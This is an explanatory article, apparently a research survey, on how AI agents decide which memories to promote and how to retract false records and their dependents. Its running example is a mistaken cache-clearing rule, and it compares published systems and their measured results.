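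About 90% of the flagged queries were wrong. The program missed many other wrong queries, so the absence of a flag was only weak evidence that a query was right. Even so, the agent answered 56.9% of questions correctly with this correction, compared with 54.0% when it relied on its own grades and 52.4% with no memory. These figures are averages over two orderings of the questions, in which the gains over self-grading were 1.9 and 3.9 points. Crude signals from running the query helped because the model's opinion of the query couldn't influence them.

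### When the model also writes the test

Vali's *Active Dreaming Memory* describes a check that lies between self-assessment and an outcome check. The system groups similar failures, and a language model proposes a rule to prevent them. The model then invents a new situation where the rule should help. The system tries the rule in that situation, using either a simulated environment or one that a language model plays out, and promotes the rule if the attempt succeeds.

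One rejected rule was to always use a type of database query that keeps unmatched rows, which failed on a task that needed only the matching ones. The check rejected 35% of proposed rules, and Vali puts the false-promotion rate at 4.2%. When the model only reflected on each rule, it rejected 12%, and the false-promotion rate was 18%. These figures are weak evidence for the size of the benefit because they come from 100 attempts at promotion in a single-author preprint, and 4.2% doesn't correspond to a whole number of rules out of either the 100 proposed or the 65 that passed.

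Such a test adds more when something outside the model determines the result. If the model writes a query and a real database runs it, the output can show that the model is wrong. If a language model also simulates the database, the same error can affect the rule, the test and the result. Vali gives the example of a false rule that all web services use one login method. The rule passed because the model had made up a service that used that method. For the cache note, a model would probably make up a project with a corrupt cache, where clearing the cache fixes the build.

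### Would the build have passed anyway?

Monday's second build was a real outcome, and the build server recorded it. The agent's mistake was to give the cache the credit. *MemCredit* (2026) defines a memory's credit as the difference it makes to the expected result:

$$\Delta(S) = V(S \cup \{m\}) - V(S)$$

*V* is the expected outcome, *m* is the memory, and *S* is the rest of the agent's prompt. If the network fault would have gone away by itself, the second build had the same chance of passing with or without the note, so the note's credit is zero, even if every build after a clearing succeeds.

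A check can confirm a record only if the check could have failed. Suppose, for illustration, that the note and the network fault are equally likely explanations at first. If the note is true, a build passes 99% of the time after the agent clears the cache and 5% of the time with the cache in place. If the network was at fault, the second attempt passes 95% of the time whether or not the agent clears the cache.

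| What the agent does after a failure | Result | Likelihood ratio for the note | Chance that the note is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears the cache and rebuilds | Pass | 0.99/0.95 = 1.04 | 51% |
| Rebuilds with the cache in place | Pass | 0.05/0.95 = 0.05 | 5% |
| Rebuilds with the cache in place | Fail | 0.95/0.05 = 19 | 95% |

Five separate successes after clearing the cache would raise the chance to only 55%. The agent would learn far more from one rebuild with the cache in place, whether it succeeded or failed.

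That test can still mislead if the network stays down longer. The agent could copy the project and run two builds at the same time, one with the cache and one without. A network fault would probably affect both. If only the build with the cache failed, and this happened again on a few more tries, the note would have real support.

### Paired tests in practice

*SEDM* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2025) uses paired tests to decide whether to promote a memory. The program runs a task several times with the memory and several times without it, then compares the results. It can repeat the task that produced the memory, but this may overestimate the memory's value because the agent has already seen that task. A stricter version uses other, similar tasks and drops any memory that contains the answer to one of them.

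The same paper shows how often a memory gets undeserved credit or blame for an outcome. On a set of questions that require combining several facts, 78% of the training pairs ended the same way with and without the retrieved memories. A program that logged only the runs with memory would have treated those results as evidence about the memories.

This method might not reject the cache note. Liu and colleagues store summaries of what each tool returned, so that a program can replay a task without its original environment. A summary of Monday's builds can't show what would have happened if the cache had been left alone. The rule is also meant to keep out harmful memories, so the note could stay in the store if builds passed equally often with and without it.

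*COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) tests alternatives in a restored copy of the original situation. When an action fails, the program tries up to four small changes to it and stores one only if a real checker, such as a test suite or a database, shows an improvement. For example, when a request is for people "at least 18", the query might wrongly search for ages above 18. The program tries "18 or above" on the same data and stores the correction for use only on requests that include the boundary.

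With gpt-oss-120b, adding these corrections raised success by an average of 12.6 percentage points over 12 benchmarks. They did harm where their conditions didn't hold. For example, a later request for people "strictly above" 18 needs the original query. *MemCredit* points out that a memory's credit depends on the context in which it is used, so a paired test on this project's builds would be weak evidence about another project's cache.

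Rewriting a memory raises the same problem of assigning credit. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) notes that good results after a rewrite may come from information that was already in the memory. It therefore compares the agent's performance using the version from just before the rewrite with its performance using the version from just after.

### Records that actions can't test

Some true and useful records have no test of this kind. A record that a user prefers DD/MM/YYYY dates is true because the user has that preference. A complaint can show that the agent recorded the wrong preference, but no experiment can confirm the right one independently of what the user says or does.

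An agent can't confirm a record of a past event by acting on it. For example, nothing the agent does now will show whether Monday's first build failed, so it has to rely on the log from that day. If it runs the build again, it tests a general claim about builds, which is a different record.

Other tests are possible but too dangerous. An agent shouldn't make a large payment to find out whether a user really wants it to skip confirmation. Similarly, changing the branch to test the Friday freeze could cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent. A locked branch would refute the contractor's claim, but an unlocked one wouldn't refute the owner's rule, because people may have agreed to the freeze without enforcing it in software. The agent should therefore ask the owner.

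## How would a complete promotion rule work, and what would it cost?

No single check works for every record. An agent can confirm a file's version number by opening the file, but it can't determine why a build failed just by opening a file. A complete promotion rule would therefore need several checks and a way to choose among them. The procedure below combines checks that researchers have mostly tested separately. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, so its error rate is unknown.

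### Six steps

Recall frequency keeps one job, which is to decide the order of work. The program checks the most often retrieved candidates first, because an error in one of them would affect the most tasks. Each candidate then goes through six steps:

1. Classify the claim as a person's preference or decision, a fact about the environment, a causal rule, or a report of what the agent did. Reject text that no later task could use, such as a file listing.
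2. Trace the claim to the original messages and tool outputs, and count all copies and restatements of one event as a single observation.
3. Check the whole meaning against those events, and keep any doubt, date or limit that the source expressed.
4. Search for counterevidence, both in the semantic store and in the raw events.
5. Look for the corroboration that this type of claim needs.
6. Promote the record, reject it, leave it in the episodic store, or send it to a person.

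GovMem, the closest existing design, has no option to leave a record in the episodic store, and it sent 69% of its real candidates to people for review. Adding that option lets the program keep a plausible but unconfirmed note without asking a person to review it.

Some evidence supports starting with the type of claim. In *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) scored candidate memories on likely usefulness, support in the conversation, novelty, recency and type of content. Stable types, such as preferences, scored higher than passing states. Removing content type lowered F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 0.583 to 0.476, while removing any other factor lowered it by less than 0.03. However, the test mainly measured whether a memory was worth keeping, not whether it was true.

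Their system also adds the five scores, so a candidate with little support could pass because it looks new and useful. In the six steps, a record that fails the check of its meaning can't compensate by doing well on the other checks.

For counterevidence, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose a formal check. Their design, called SSGM, is a conceptual framework that they haven't tested. Before each write, a program compares the proposed update $\Delta M$ with a protected set of core facts, $M_{\text{core}}$. It rejects the update if the two can't both be true:

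$$\Delta M \wedge M_{\text{core}} \models \bot$$

If the Friday freeze were a core fact, this check would reject a claim that the release branch is always open. But it would accept the cache note, which contradicts no other rule, so the search has to include raw events too. The build server's history probably contains many builds that passed with the cache in place, and each of them contradicts "builds fail unless the cache is cleared".

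A contradiction can also mean that something has changed. SurrealDB's *The accuracy promise*, the database company's description of its own agent memory product, distinguishes change from disagreement. A newer statement from the same stream of information replaces the old one, which stays in the history with an end date. When different kinds of source disagree, the product explicitly records the uncertainty instead of accepting the latest statement. The company reports no test of how well this works.

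### What each type of claim needs

| Type of claim | Example | Corroboration needed | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's own preference or decision | The user prefers DD/MM/YYYY; the owner freezes the branch on Fridays | One clear statement from that person, or the same choice on several separate occasions | Ask the person |
| A fact about the environment | The project uses version 2.1.4 | A fresh reading of the authoritative source, such as the file or an identity directory | Leave the record episodic and look the fact up when a task needs it |
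| A causal rule | Builds fail unless the cache is cleared | Results with and without the supposed cause, from a test that could have gone the other way | Leave the record episodic and run the test at the next safe opportunity |
| A report of the agent's past actions | The agent deleted the cache on Monday | A log that a program wrote at the time, not the agent's own summary | Reject the report, or mark it as the agent's account |

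Copilot already treats some of these types differently. It rechecks only facts about a repository against the code, and according to GitHub, its code reviewer doesn't use personal preferences.

Some records combine two types of claim. "The owner wants the cache cleared because it breaks builds" contains a preference and a causal rule, so a program should split it and check both parts, and also check that the broken builds are the owner's reason. The owner's statement establishes the preference but doesn't establish that the cache breaks builds.

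### How likely a record must be

The evidence needed also depends on what a mistake would cost. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Let *p* be the probability that a record is true, *F* the cost of promoting a false record, and *M* the cost of withholding a true one. Promotion has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$, and withholding has an expected cost of $pM$. Promotion is the better choice when

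$$(1-p)F < pM \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* describes a classic model by Pauker and Kassirer for finding the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good.

Suppose a false promotion does 20 times as much harm as withholding a true record, so *F* is 20 and *M* is 1. The threshold is then 20/21, or about 95%. In the earlier example, a note with three recalls had an 82% chance of being true, so the cache note fails if its recalls are the only evidence for it. If a note like this passed a test with a likelihood ratio of 9, its odds would rise from 4.44 to 40, and its probability to about 98%.

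The ratios of several checks multiply only if the checks' errors are independent. A second test like the first would raise the probability from 97.6% to 99.7% if their errors were independent, but only to about 98.0% if the errors had a correlation of 0.8.

The threshold should vary with the consequences of a mistake. A wrong date format is easy to correct, so *F* might be 2, which gives a threshold of 67%. For a rule that lets an agent make payments without confirmation, *F* might be 1,000 and the threshold 99.9%. An agent will rarely have that much evidence, so a person should approve such a rule.

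These calculations need realistic probabilities, and a model's own confidence is a poor substitute for them. A team could have people judge whether a few hundred past candidates were true, then count how often each check passes the true ones and the false ones. The resulting ratios would still be rough if they rested on a single false promotion, as GovMem's do.

### Why one statement from the owner can be enough

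The project owner decided on the Friday freeze. The program traces the decision to one message from the owner and finds no copies. The stored version keeps both limits, so it covers only the release branch on Fridays. No later statement from the owner contradicts it.

One message from the owner is enough corroboration here because the owner would be unlikely to mention a Friday freeze that didn't exist. If owners are right about their own rules 98% of the time, that message alone puts the record above the 95% threshold.

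The threshold for this record should probably be much lower anyway. Wrongly believing in the freeze might delay a change by a day, while missing a real freeze could send an unwanted change to customers. If *F* is 1 and *M* is 5, the threshold is 17%. For the contractor's claim that the owner has lifted the freeze, wrongly believing it is the more harmful error. The contractor is also reporting someone else's decision, so the agent should ask the owner.

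The cache note fails at several steps. Its five records come from one guess, Monday's log doesn't support "unless", and earlier successful builds contradict it. The program would reject that wording but could keep an accurate episodic record: "On Monday a build failed, and the next build passed after the agent deleted the cache." If builds keep failing, this record gives the agent a reason to run the test with and without the cache.

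### Lost records, reviews and delay

The next table applies the 20-to-1 weighting to the earlier example of 1,000 candidates, 800 of them true. The test in the last three rows passes 90% of true records and 10% of false ones. The total counts 20 for each false promotion and 1 for each true record withheld, but leaves out the resources used for testing.

| Rule | True records promoted | False records promoted | True records withheld | Total cost |
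|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote everything | 800 | 200 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Promote after three recalls | 240 | 54 | 560 | 1,640 |
| Promote nothing | 0 | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Require one test | 720 | 20 | 80 | 480 |
| Require two tests with a correlation of 0.8 | 706 | 16 | 94 | About 420 |
| Require two independent tests | 648 | 2 | 152 | 192 |

Under these assumptions, promoting by recall does about twice as much harm as promoting nothing. It would be better only if a false promotion were less than about 4.4 times as harmful as withholding a true record.

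Real checks can lose far more than 10% of true records, as the support checks on long conversations showed. The effect on an agent's answers varies. When Zhang and Li ran their check on conversations without planted errors, the agent's answer score barely changed with Qwen2.5-32B, from 0.271 to 0.267, but fell from 0.239 to 0.202 with Llama 4 Scout. Losing a record matters most when no later event would lead the agent to write it again.

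Human review can recover some of these records, but people's time is limited. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, analyse a rule in which a program accepts cases that score above an upper cutoff, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest to a person. If all errors are equally bad, the best cases to review are those with scores closest to 50%.

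With unequal costs, the most useful reviews are elsewhere. A reviewer who is always right saves the expected cost of the better automatic decision:

$$\text{value of a review} = \min\big(pM,\ (1-p)F\big)$$

With *F* at 20 and *M* at 1, a review saves 0.5 for a record with a 50% chance of being true, 0.95 for one at the 95% threshold, and 0.2 for one at 99%. If a review costs 0.6, people should review only records with a 60% to 97% chance of being true. The cache note would fall in that range at 82%, but not after passing the test. Muric and Minton assume perfect reviewers, but GovMem's two reviewers initially agreed on only 59% of difficult cases, so reviews are worth somewhat less than the formula gives.

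Model calls usually cost less than human review. Zhang and colleagues' system took about 2.6 seconds per candidate, nearly all of it for one language model call. At that speed, processing 1,000 candidates one after another would take about 44 minutes. Running several separate checks on each candidate would take longer but could be done overnight.

Zhang and Li's support check took 264 to 363 milliseconds when it scored each fact five times. A faster version gives the model one yes-or-no question and uses the probability it assigns to "yes". This took 23 to 28 milliseconds and worked well on short, structured texts. With every model they tested, it did worse than repeated scoring on long conversations.

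Testing a causal rule can take much more work, because the agent may have to run extra builds. Delaying promotion does little harm if searches can still find the episodic record. For agents that have to respond quickly, Lam and colleagues suggest updating memory first and cleaning it up in the background. This shortens the wait, but other sessions could use a false rule before the program checks it.

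### Could the agent still learn?

The strongest objection to strict promotion is that it could prevent an agent from learning. Lam and colleagues warn that their own design could cause "ossification" if it rejects everything that conflicts with established memory. If a user moved house, for example, the agent might refuse to store the new address. They regard distinguishing a real update from a gradual distortion as an unsolved problem.

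The danger is greater when the established memory is false. If the cache note became a core fact, SSGM's contradiction check could reject a correct report that a build passed with the cache in place. A promotion rule should therefore never protect an entry from new raw observations. In the six steps, a conflicting observation counts as evidence against the entry, and a new address from the user replaces the old one because the user is the authority on their own address.

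Withholding promotion also deletes nothing, so the agent can still find an unpromoted note, read the events behind it and use it for the current task. RecMem relies on its raw store, and agents in *More Memory, Worse Agents* succeeded with logs alone. Both suggest that agents can learn this way.

The objection is stronger for causal rules that an agent can't safely test. The agent might have to work out the same lesson from its notes repeatedly, and a search might miss the notes. If withholding true rules does real harm, the team should give *M* a higher value, which lowers the threshold. An agent that repairs rare faults might need such lessons badly enough to justify a false-promotion rate of 10% or more, as long as each mistake is easy to reverse.

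### Checking records when the agent uses them

An agent could instead store records without checking them first, and check each one only when a task needs it. The later check is still needed because without it, errors spread through the memory, as Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *From Storage to Experience*.

Before choosing this approach for Copilot, GitHub considered a separate service to remove duplicates, resolve conflicts and delete stale entries. It expected that service to be complex and expensive to run, and Copilot would still have had to handle code changes when it used a memory. In a test on past projects, using memory raised the code reviewer's precision by 3% and its recall by 4%, even though GitHub had deliberately included many memories from abandoned branches.

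Another reason to wait is that a program can't predict which details will matter. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a summary that reduces a "severe peanut allergy" to "dietary preferences". If the user later asks whether a snack is safe, the summary won't contain the answer.

The TierMem system keeps both the summaries and the full history. It divides the history into unchangeable pages of about 1,000 tokens and links each summary to the pages behind it. When a question arrives, the program retrieves summaries, and a small model called the router checks whether they contain enough to answer it. If they don't, the program opens the linked pages and searches further if necessary. In one case, the summaries recorded that Joanna had recommended a book series to Nate but not its title, so the router sent the question to the full history.

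The table shows the results on LoCoMo, including the tokens that the router uses.

| Method | Correct answers | Input tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 260 | 1.2 |
| TierMem | 85.1% | 3,980 | 6.8 |
| Full history every time | 87.3% | 7,398 | 17.2 |

TierMem got most of the benefit of the full history with about 46% fewer input tokens. Links raised accuracy from 77.5% to 81.7% on questions that the router sent to the full history. But the router missed 28% of the questions that needed the full history.

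After TierMem opens the original pages, it can also save what it finds as a new summary linked to them, so it promotes a detail only once a question has needed it. Zhu and colleagues ran the same 1,540 questions three times and saved new findings between runs. Questions answered from summaries rose from 932 to 1,245, and the average number of tokens fell from 3,958 to 2,419. Accuracy stayed almost the same, at 85.1% in the first run and 84.5% in the third. Token use would probably fall less with new questions.

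The router checks whether information is missing, but not whether it is false. "Builds fail unless the cache is cleared" fully answers "Why did the build fail?", so the router would probably not open the log, even if the claim were false.

Liu and Ding (2026) tested checks that do consider whether a memory should influence an answer in *What to Admit and How to Present*. Before an agent responds, a language model classifies the retrieved memories, and fixed rules determine which enter the prompt. One version keeps uncertain constraints and current preferences but excludes uncertain beliefs and unverified facts. Another version first splits each memory into separate claims. The table shows failure rates in percent on 300 questions of each kind.

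| Failure | All memories included | Whole memories checked | Separate claims checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preference distorts a factual answer | 45 | 24 | 20 |
| The agent uses a preference where it doesn't apply | 33 | 27 | 25 |
| A memory overrides conflicting evidence | 92 | 85 | 84 |
| The agent ignores a preference that it should use | 15 | 22 | 20 |

The checks worked well for factual questions but also made agents ignore useful preferences more often. They did little when a memory conflicted with evidence in front of the agent. Changing the labels on the memories didn't help much, and failure rates were between 82% and 85% for every wording tested. With no memory, the failure rate was zero, but the agent made almost no use of preferences. A check at the time of use can therefore come too late to stop a false record, because the agent tends to believe whatever passes the check.

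Which approach needs the fewest checks depends on how often the agent uses its records. Suppose it writes 1,000 notes and later retrieves 100 of them three times each. Checking every note before promotion takes 1,000 checks, and checking at every use takes 300. Checking each note once for promotion, when a search first retrieves it, takes only 100. A standing rule that loads in 200 sessions would need 200 checks at use but only one at promotion, as long as the facts behind it don't change.

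An agent can combine the two approaches according to the type of claim. It can look up facts about the environment when it needs them, because the source is available then and may have changed. It can promote a preference after one clear statement, but still check whether the preference applies to the current task. It needs to test a causal rule before promoting it, because in the middle of a task it will usually follow the rule instead of testing it.

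## How can a false record be removed after it has been promoted?

Suppose the cache note reached the semantic store before the team adopted any of these checks. Weeks later, a developer finds the download error in Monday's log, and the owner deletes the note. By then, other records repeat the claim or depend on it, and those records remain in place.

Correcting a false record but keeping the conclusions drawn from it can make an agent less accurate. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, corrected false facts in an agent's memory but left the conclusions it had drawn from them. The agent then answered 90.7% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 99.6% when they also removed the outdated conclusions. On a public benchmark where each answer depends on a chain of facts, keeping an outdated intermediate conclusion lowered one model's accuracy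 from 92% to 55%.

### Retracting the cache note

In the graph below, each record depends on the one it branches from. Two records also have support of their own.

```
Monday's build logs
└── Cache note: "builds fail unless the cache is cleared"
    ├── Four later answers that name the cache as the cause
    ├── Troubleshooting rule: "clear the cache before every build"
    │   ├── Upgrade rule: "clear the cache after a compiler upgrade"
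    │   │     (own support: a direct instruction from the owner)
    │   └── Conclusion: "builds on this project are slow"
    │       └── Planned action: recommend a faster server
    └── Project summary: "The cache causes build failures.
        The release branch is frozen on Fridays."
          (own support for the second sentence: the owner's remark)
```

A program can retract the note by working down the graph and asking what support each record has left.

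| Step | Record | Remaining support | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cache note | None | Withdraw it, but keep Monday's logs |
| 2 | Four later answers | None, because the agent wrote them after reading the note | Withdraw the explanation, but keep the build results |
| 3 | Troubleshooting rule | None | Withdraw it |
| 4 | Upgrade rule | The owner's instruction | Keep it, and remove its link to the troubleshooting rule |
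| 5 | Project summary | The owner's remark, for the second sentence only | Rewrite it from that remark |
| 6 | "Builds on this project are slow" | Build times measured with an empty cache | Measure again with the cache in place |
| 7 | Server recommendation | None until the new measurement | Put it on hold |

If the program counted the four later answers as separate support for the troubleshooting rule, the rule would wrongly survive.

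### Truth maintenance

AI researchers developed a method for this kind of retraction long before language models. A *truth maintenance system* stores the justifications for each belief. A justification is a set of premises that together support the belief, and a belief can have several. In the version that Jon Doyle published in 1979, the program labels each belief "in" or "out". A belief *b* stays in if every premise *p* in at least one of its justifications *J* is in:

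$$\mathrm{in}(b) \iff \exists J \in \mathcal{J}(b)\ \ \forall p \in J:\ \mathrm{in}(p)$$

The support must also start outside the beliefs in question, so two beliefs can't just support each other. This requirement excludes the four later answers.

Johan de Kleer's version, from 1986, labels each belief with the sets of assumptions that would support it. Let *c* be Monday's guess about the cache, *o* the owner's instruction about upgrades, and *f* the owner's remark about Fridays. The labels are then:

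- Troubleshooting rule: {*c*}
- Upgrade rule: {*c*} or {*o*}
- Project summary: {*c*, *f*}

Withdrawing *c* eliminates every set that contains it. The upgrade rule stays because {*o*} remains, but the troubleshooting rule is removed. The summary loses its only set, so its second sentence is removed with it, even though that sentence is true. Storing the two sentences as separate claims would prevent this loss.

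Much of the method suits agent memory. A program can store justifications, use them to trace what depended on a failed premise, and keep any belief with independent support. It can also withdraw a belief without adopting the opposite one, which *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) describes as the difference between contraction and revision. For example, an agent that retracts the cache note shouldn't then record that the cache never causes failures.

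Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PACMI* that the older systems received explicit justifications, whereas a language model working with free text has to infer how new evidence relates to old memories. A search also ranks records, so the labels "in" and "out" may be too coarse. PACMI uses four states, including one for records that need verification and another for those useful only as history. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the Sydney record shouldn't affect restaurant suggestions, but it is still useful for answering questions about where the user used to live.

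Rebuilding a summary is also less reliable than rebuilding software. *MemShift* (2026) notes that software build systems benefit from discarding outdated results because they can rebuild them deterministically. A language model that rewrites a summary might produce a different one each time or repeat the original mistake.

### Finding the records that depend on it

A program can record dependencies when the agent writes a conclusion, or try to infer them later. Recording them early is easier, because the premises are usually still in the prompt.

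*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests early recording with a system called Tether. In its simulated chats, an agent publishes items such as software libraries after checking that they are safe. In one case, a library passed because the model it used had passed, and that model had passed because its signing key was valid. Much later, the user mentioned that someone had revoked the key. That message didn't name the library, so a search for the library found only the old "passed" result.

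Tether stores what each result depends on and marks the result as unsettled if any part of that support fails. With Tether, the agent published 0.3% of the items that had become unsafe because of a failure elsewhere in the chain of dependencies, compared with 62% when its memory stored facts separately. It also made 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. Marking every result as unsettled after any failure was equally safe but took 32% more checks than Tether. But when the user explained the dependencies in a different session from the check, the agent with Tether published between 9.4% and 22.1% of the unsafe items.

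Later inference can fill some of these gaps. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes StateGraph, which first proposes pairs of records that might be connected. It then uses a language model to assess whether the second record would still hold if the first became invalid and nothing else changed. StateGraph withdraws a record only if it strictly depends on the failed one and has no independent support. It marks records that depend on the failed one less strongly as uncertain.

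On 50 cases that the researchers wrote, StateGraph identified affected records better than their version of an existing system. Its lead was 6.9 percentage points for records one step from the change and 26 points for those three or more steps away. It used about 12,500 tokens and 92 seconds per case, compared with 3,500 tokens and 45 seconds for an ordinary search-based memory.

### How much to withdraw

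A conclusion linked to a false record may still be true. In Chae and colleagues' main test, only about a quarter of the records downstream of a correction were wrong. A conclusion that requires either A *or* B still holds if A turns out to be false and B is true, but one that requires both does not. A program that keeps every record with at least one unaffected premise would therefore keep some false ones.

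Chae and colleagues define a *certificate* as a set of premises that guarantees the conclusion, whatever the other premises are. As long as a certificate holds, the program can leave the record alone. They had a language model link each conclusion only to the memories that materially supported it. In the longest chains, following these links reached only about half of all downstream records, but 95% to 100% of the wrong ones. The same number of random links, with the same overall accuracy, reached about two-thirds of the wrong ones.

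In full runs, this selective approach needed about 44% fewer updates than updating everything downstream. But with one model, choosing the links took about 100,000 tokens per run, while skipping updates saved only about 2,500. For short conclusions like these, updating everything would use fewer tokens.

*MemoRepair* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that immediately withdraws everything derived from a failed record, rebuilds what it can from the remaining evidence, and returns only replacements that pass validation. Six memory systems without this step left 70% to 94% of the affected records available to the agent. MemoRepair left none, which follows from its design if the program knows every dependency. When the researchers removed 1% of the dependency links, 17.7% of the affected records stayed available.

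Withdrawing every dependent record can also do harm, because many of them may never be restored. Depending on the test, MemoRepair produced valid replacements for 5% to 45% of the records it classified as repairable. For the cache note, temporarily withholding every dependent record would do little harm, since the owner could confirm the upgrade rule in one message.

### Deleting the originals leaves copies

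Some systems delete the original record but keep its summaries. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, a study by Chen, Zhang and colleagues published by the software company Workday, tested how much this removes. The researchers added made-up secret codes, such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829", to long conversations, which the memory program stored in full, as key facts or as one-sentence summaries. After deletion, they tried to get the agent to reveal the codes.

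The table shows how often they recovered a code from a memory of key facts.

| Deletion method | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Delete nothing | 21% | 20% |
| Delete the code from the raw records only | 21% | 22% |
| Also rewrite, remove or redact the derived copies | 0% | 0% |

Deleting only the raw records made essentially no difference because the codes remained in the derived facts. All three ways of treating the derived copies worked equally well.

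These deletion tests used only 50 conversation histories and looked for exact codes, which are easy to find. A false belief is harder to trace because a summary can reword it. A search for "builds fail unless the cache is cleared" could easily miss "this project has a fragile cache", so the program would need the dependency links as well.

How much to delete also depends on the reason for deleting. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) distinguishes invalidation, which can preserve the evidence that once supported a record, from deletion, which has to cover source, derived and cached records. If a user wants private information erased, the program should remove the original log too, but if the agent drew the wrong conclusion, the program should keep the log because it is the best evidence against that conclusion.

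### When old facts make memory worse than none

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, measured what happens when outdated records remain active. In their simulation, a program chose tools for 160 tasks, and partway through, a previously reliable tool stopped working. While it was failing, the program succeeded 21% of the time with a memory that kept every record, compared with 31% with no memory. Keeping only the latest successful record also gave 21%, because the old record stayed in place until a new tool succeeded.

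TEPA gives each record a key for its subject and a value for what it claims. Two records conflict if they have the same key but incompatible values. The program counts the observations that support a record, *s*, and those that conflict with it, *f*, then estimates the chance that the record is still valid:

$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

TEPA revokes a record if *q* falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone reacts slowly, since a record with 20 supporting observations would need 49 conflicting ones before *q* fell below 0.3. TEPA also revokes a record if its recent success rate falls below 34%, once there are at least three outcomes. Revoked records go to an archive that ordinary searches don't cover, and new evidence can restore them.

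TEPA succeeded 95% of the time after the change, and most of its errors came before it had accumulated enough contrary evidence. Without revocation, its success rate fell to 21%. Clearing the whole memory after a failure gave an 80% success rate. The simulation used fixed rules instead of a language model, so these figures reflect the memory design more than how a real agent would perform.

TEPA depends on correct keys, and its success rate fell to 78% when 20% of them were wrong. It also works on individual facts and doesn't trace their consequences. On benchmark questions that combine several changing facts, it answered 4% correctly, compared with 8% for a memory that kept everything.

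TEPA wouldn't remove the cache note as long as the agent never runs a build with the cache in place, because the agent would never observe anything that conflicts with the note. If the program counts the five records that name the cache as support, *q* is 6/7, or about 86%.

### Restoring an earlier state

Another option is to restore the memory to its state before the false record was written. *MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adapts database transactions, which either complete a group of changes or undo all of them. It first checks that every word of a proposed value appears in the cited passage, in the same order. In a test, this check accepted all 60 supported updates and rejected all 179 altered ones, which had added negations, swapped details or reordered words. However, the altered updates contained the kind of error the check targets, and it would also reject many accurate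 paraphrases.

MemTxn keeps old versions of each entry and a map of which version is active. It saves the map before each update and restores the whole map if something goes wrong. One update can change several linked entries, so undoing only one would leave the others changed. In 272 tests with deliberately damaged memories, MemTxn always restored the earlier state. Undoing a single entry failed in all 136 tests where the damage went beyond that entry.

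Something outside MemTxn has to notice the problem and start the recovery. Restoring works best soon after the error. Restoring the state from before Monday would remove the cache note and everything built on it, but it would also remove the Friday freeze from active memory, because the owner mentioned it later that week. Anthropic's dreaming feature leaves the old store intact, but a customer who switches back to it faces the same trade-off if other sessions have added to the new store.

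### What should trigger a recheck

| Trigger | What it can miss | How it could apply to the cache note |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Errors that do harm before the date | The program tests the note after a set time, even without new evidence |
| Contradiction | Changes that affect a record indirectly | A build passes with the cache in place |
| Failed outcome | Errors with no visible effect | A build fails even after the agent clears the cache |
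| Corrected source | Dependencies that nobody recorded | A developer attributes Monday's failure to the network |

A corrected source is the most precise trigger, because the program can directly find the records that depend on it. Contradictions are harder to identify when they are implicit. In *TRACE* (2026), one model proposes pairs of statements that may conflict, and a verifier checks the original observations. For instance, a change of destination might invalidate a travel plan, but a later conversation about trains doesn't.

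A failed outcome does not show which record caused it. It should prompt an investigation of the records the agent used, because withdrawing all of them would also remove sound advice.

Expiry is the only one of these triggers that can work before anyone or anything exposes the error. It is useful for the cache note, as long as the recheck includes a build with the cache in place. A time limit alone can remove true records. It can also keep the note indefinitely if the limit restarts with each successful use, as Copilot's may. Fixed expiry dates suit facts that change on a known schedule, while causal rules need a date for their next test.

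### Stopping the claim from coming back

A deleted claim can return even if the program removes every record that depended on it. The events behind it are still in the episodic store, so the next scheduled search for lessons may well draw the same conclusion again. The claim will look new if the store has no record of the earlier rejection.

Deleting the episodes would prevent this, but would also destroy the evidence of the mistake. When a user deletes memories by origin, OpenClaw keeps the transcripts and marks the selected sessions as forgotten so that it doesn't process them again. This blocks whole sessions, so it could also block a true statement from the same conversation. If an entry draws on both selected and unselected sessions, OpenClaw deletes the whole entry.

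A rejection record for one claim would be more selective. For the cache note, it could contain:

- the rejected claim and its scope
- the reason for rejecting it, with a link to the download error
- the episodes that the claim came from
- the evidence that would justify reconsidering it.

The promotion program would compare each new candidate with the rejected claims by meaning, since the wording will probably differ. Let *B* be the episodes behind the rejected claim and everything derived from them, and let *E* be the evidence for the new candidate. If the two claims match, the program blocks the candidate when

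$$E \subseteq B$$

If *E* includes something new, the program checks whether the new item meets the conditions for reconsidering the claim. Another build that passes after the agent clears the cache wouldn't meet them, but a test with and without the cache could.

Ordinary searches should exclude the rejection record, because a question about failed builds could otherwise put the rejected claim back in the prompt.

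Tests of another system show why the rejection must also apply to later attempts to save the same record. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which is not the same system as MemTxn, blocks new records whose declared sources include a withdrawn one. In some tests, the program correctly rejected an outdated record, but the agent tried again. The second attempt began after the newer record was already in the store, so the outdated one no longer counted as late. With three of the five language models, none of the nine memory systems tested kept these records out.

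Agents also copied private information into shared summaries without declaring its source, and every system failed every test of this kind. A check of declared sources would likewise miss the cache note if the agent rewrote it without naming its source. This is another reason for the program to record sources itself.
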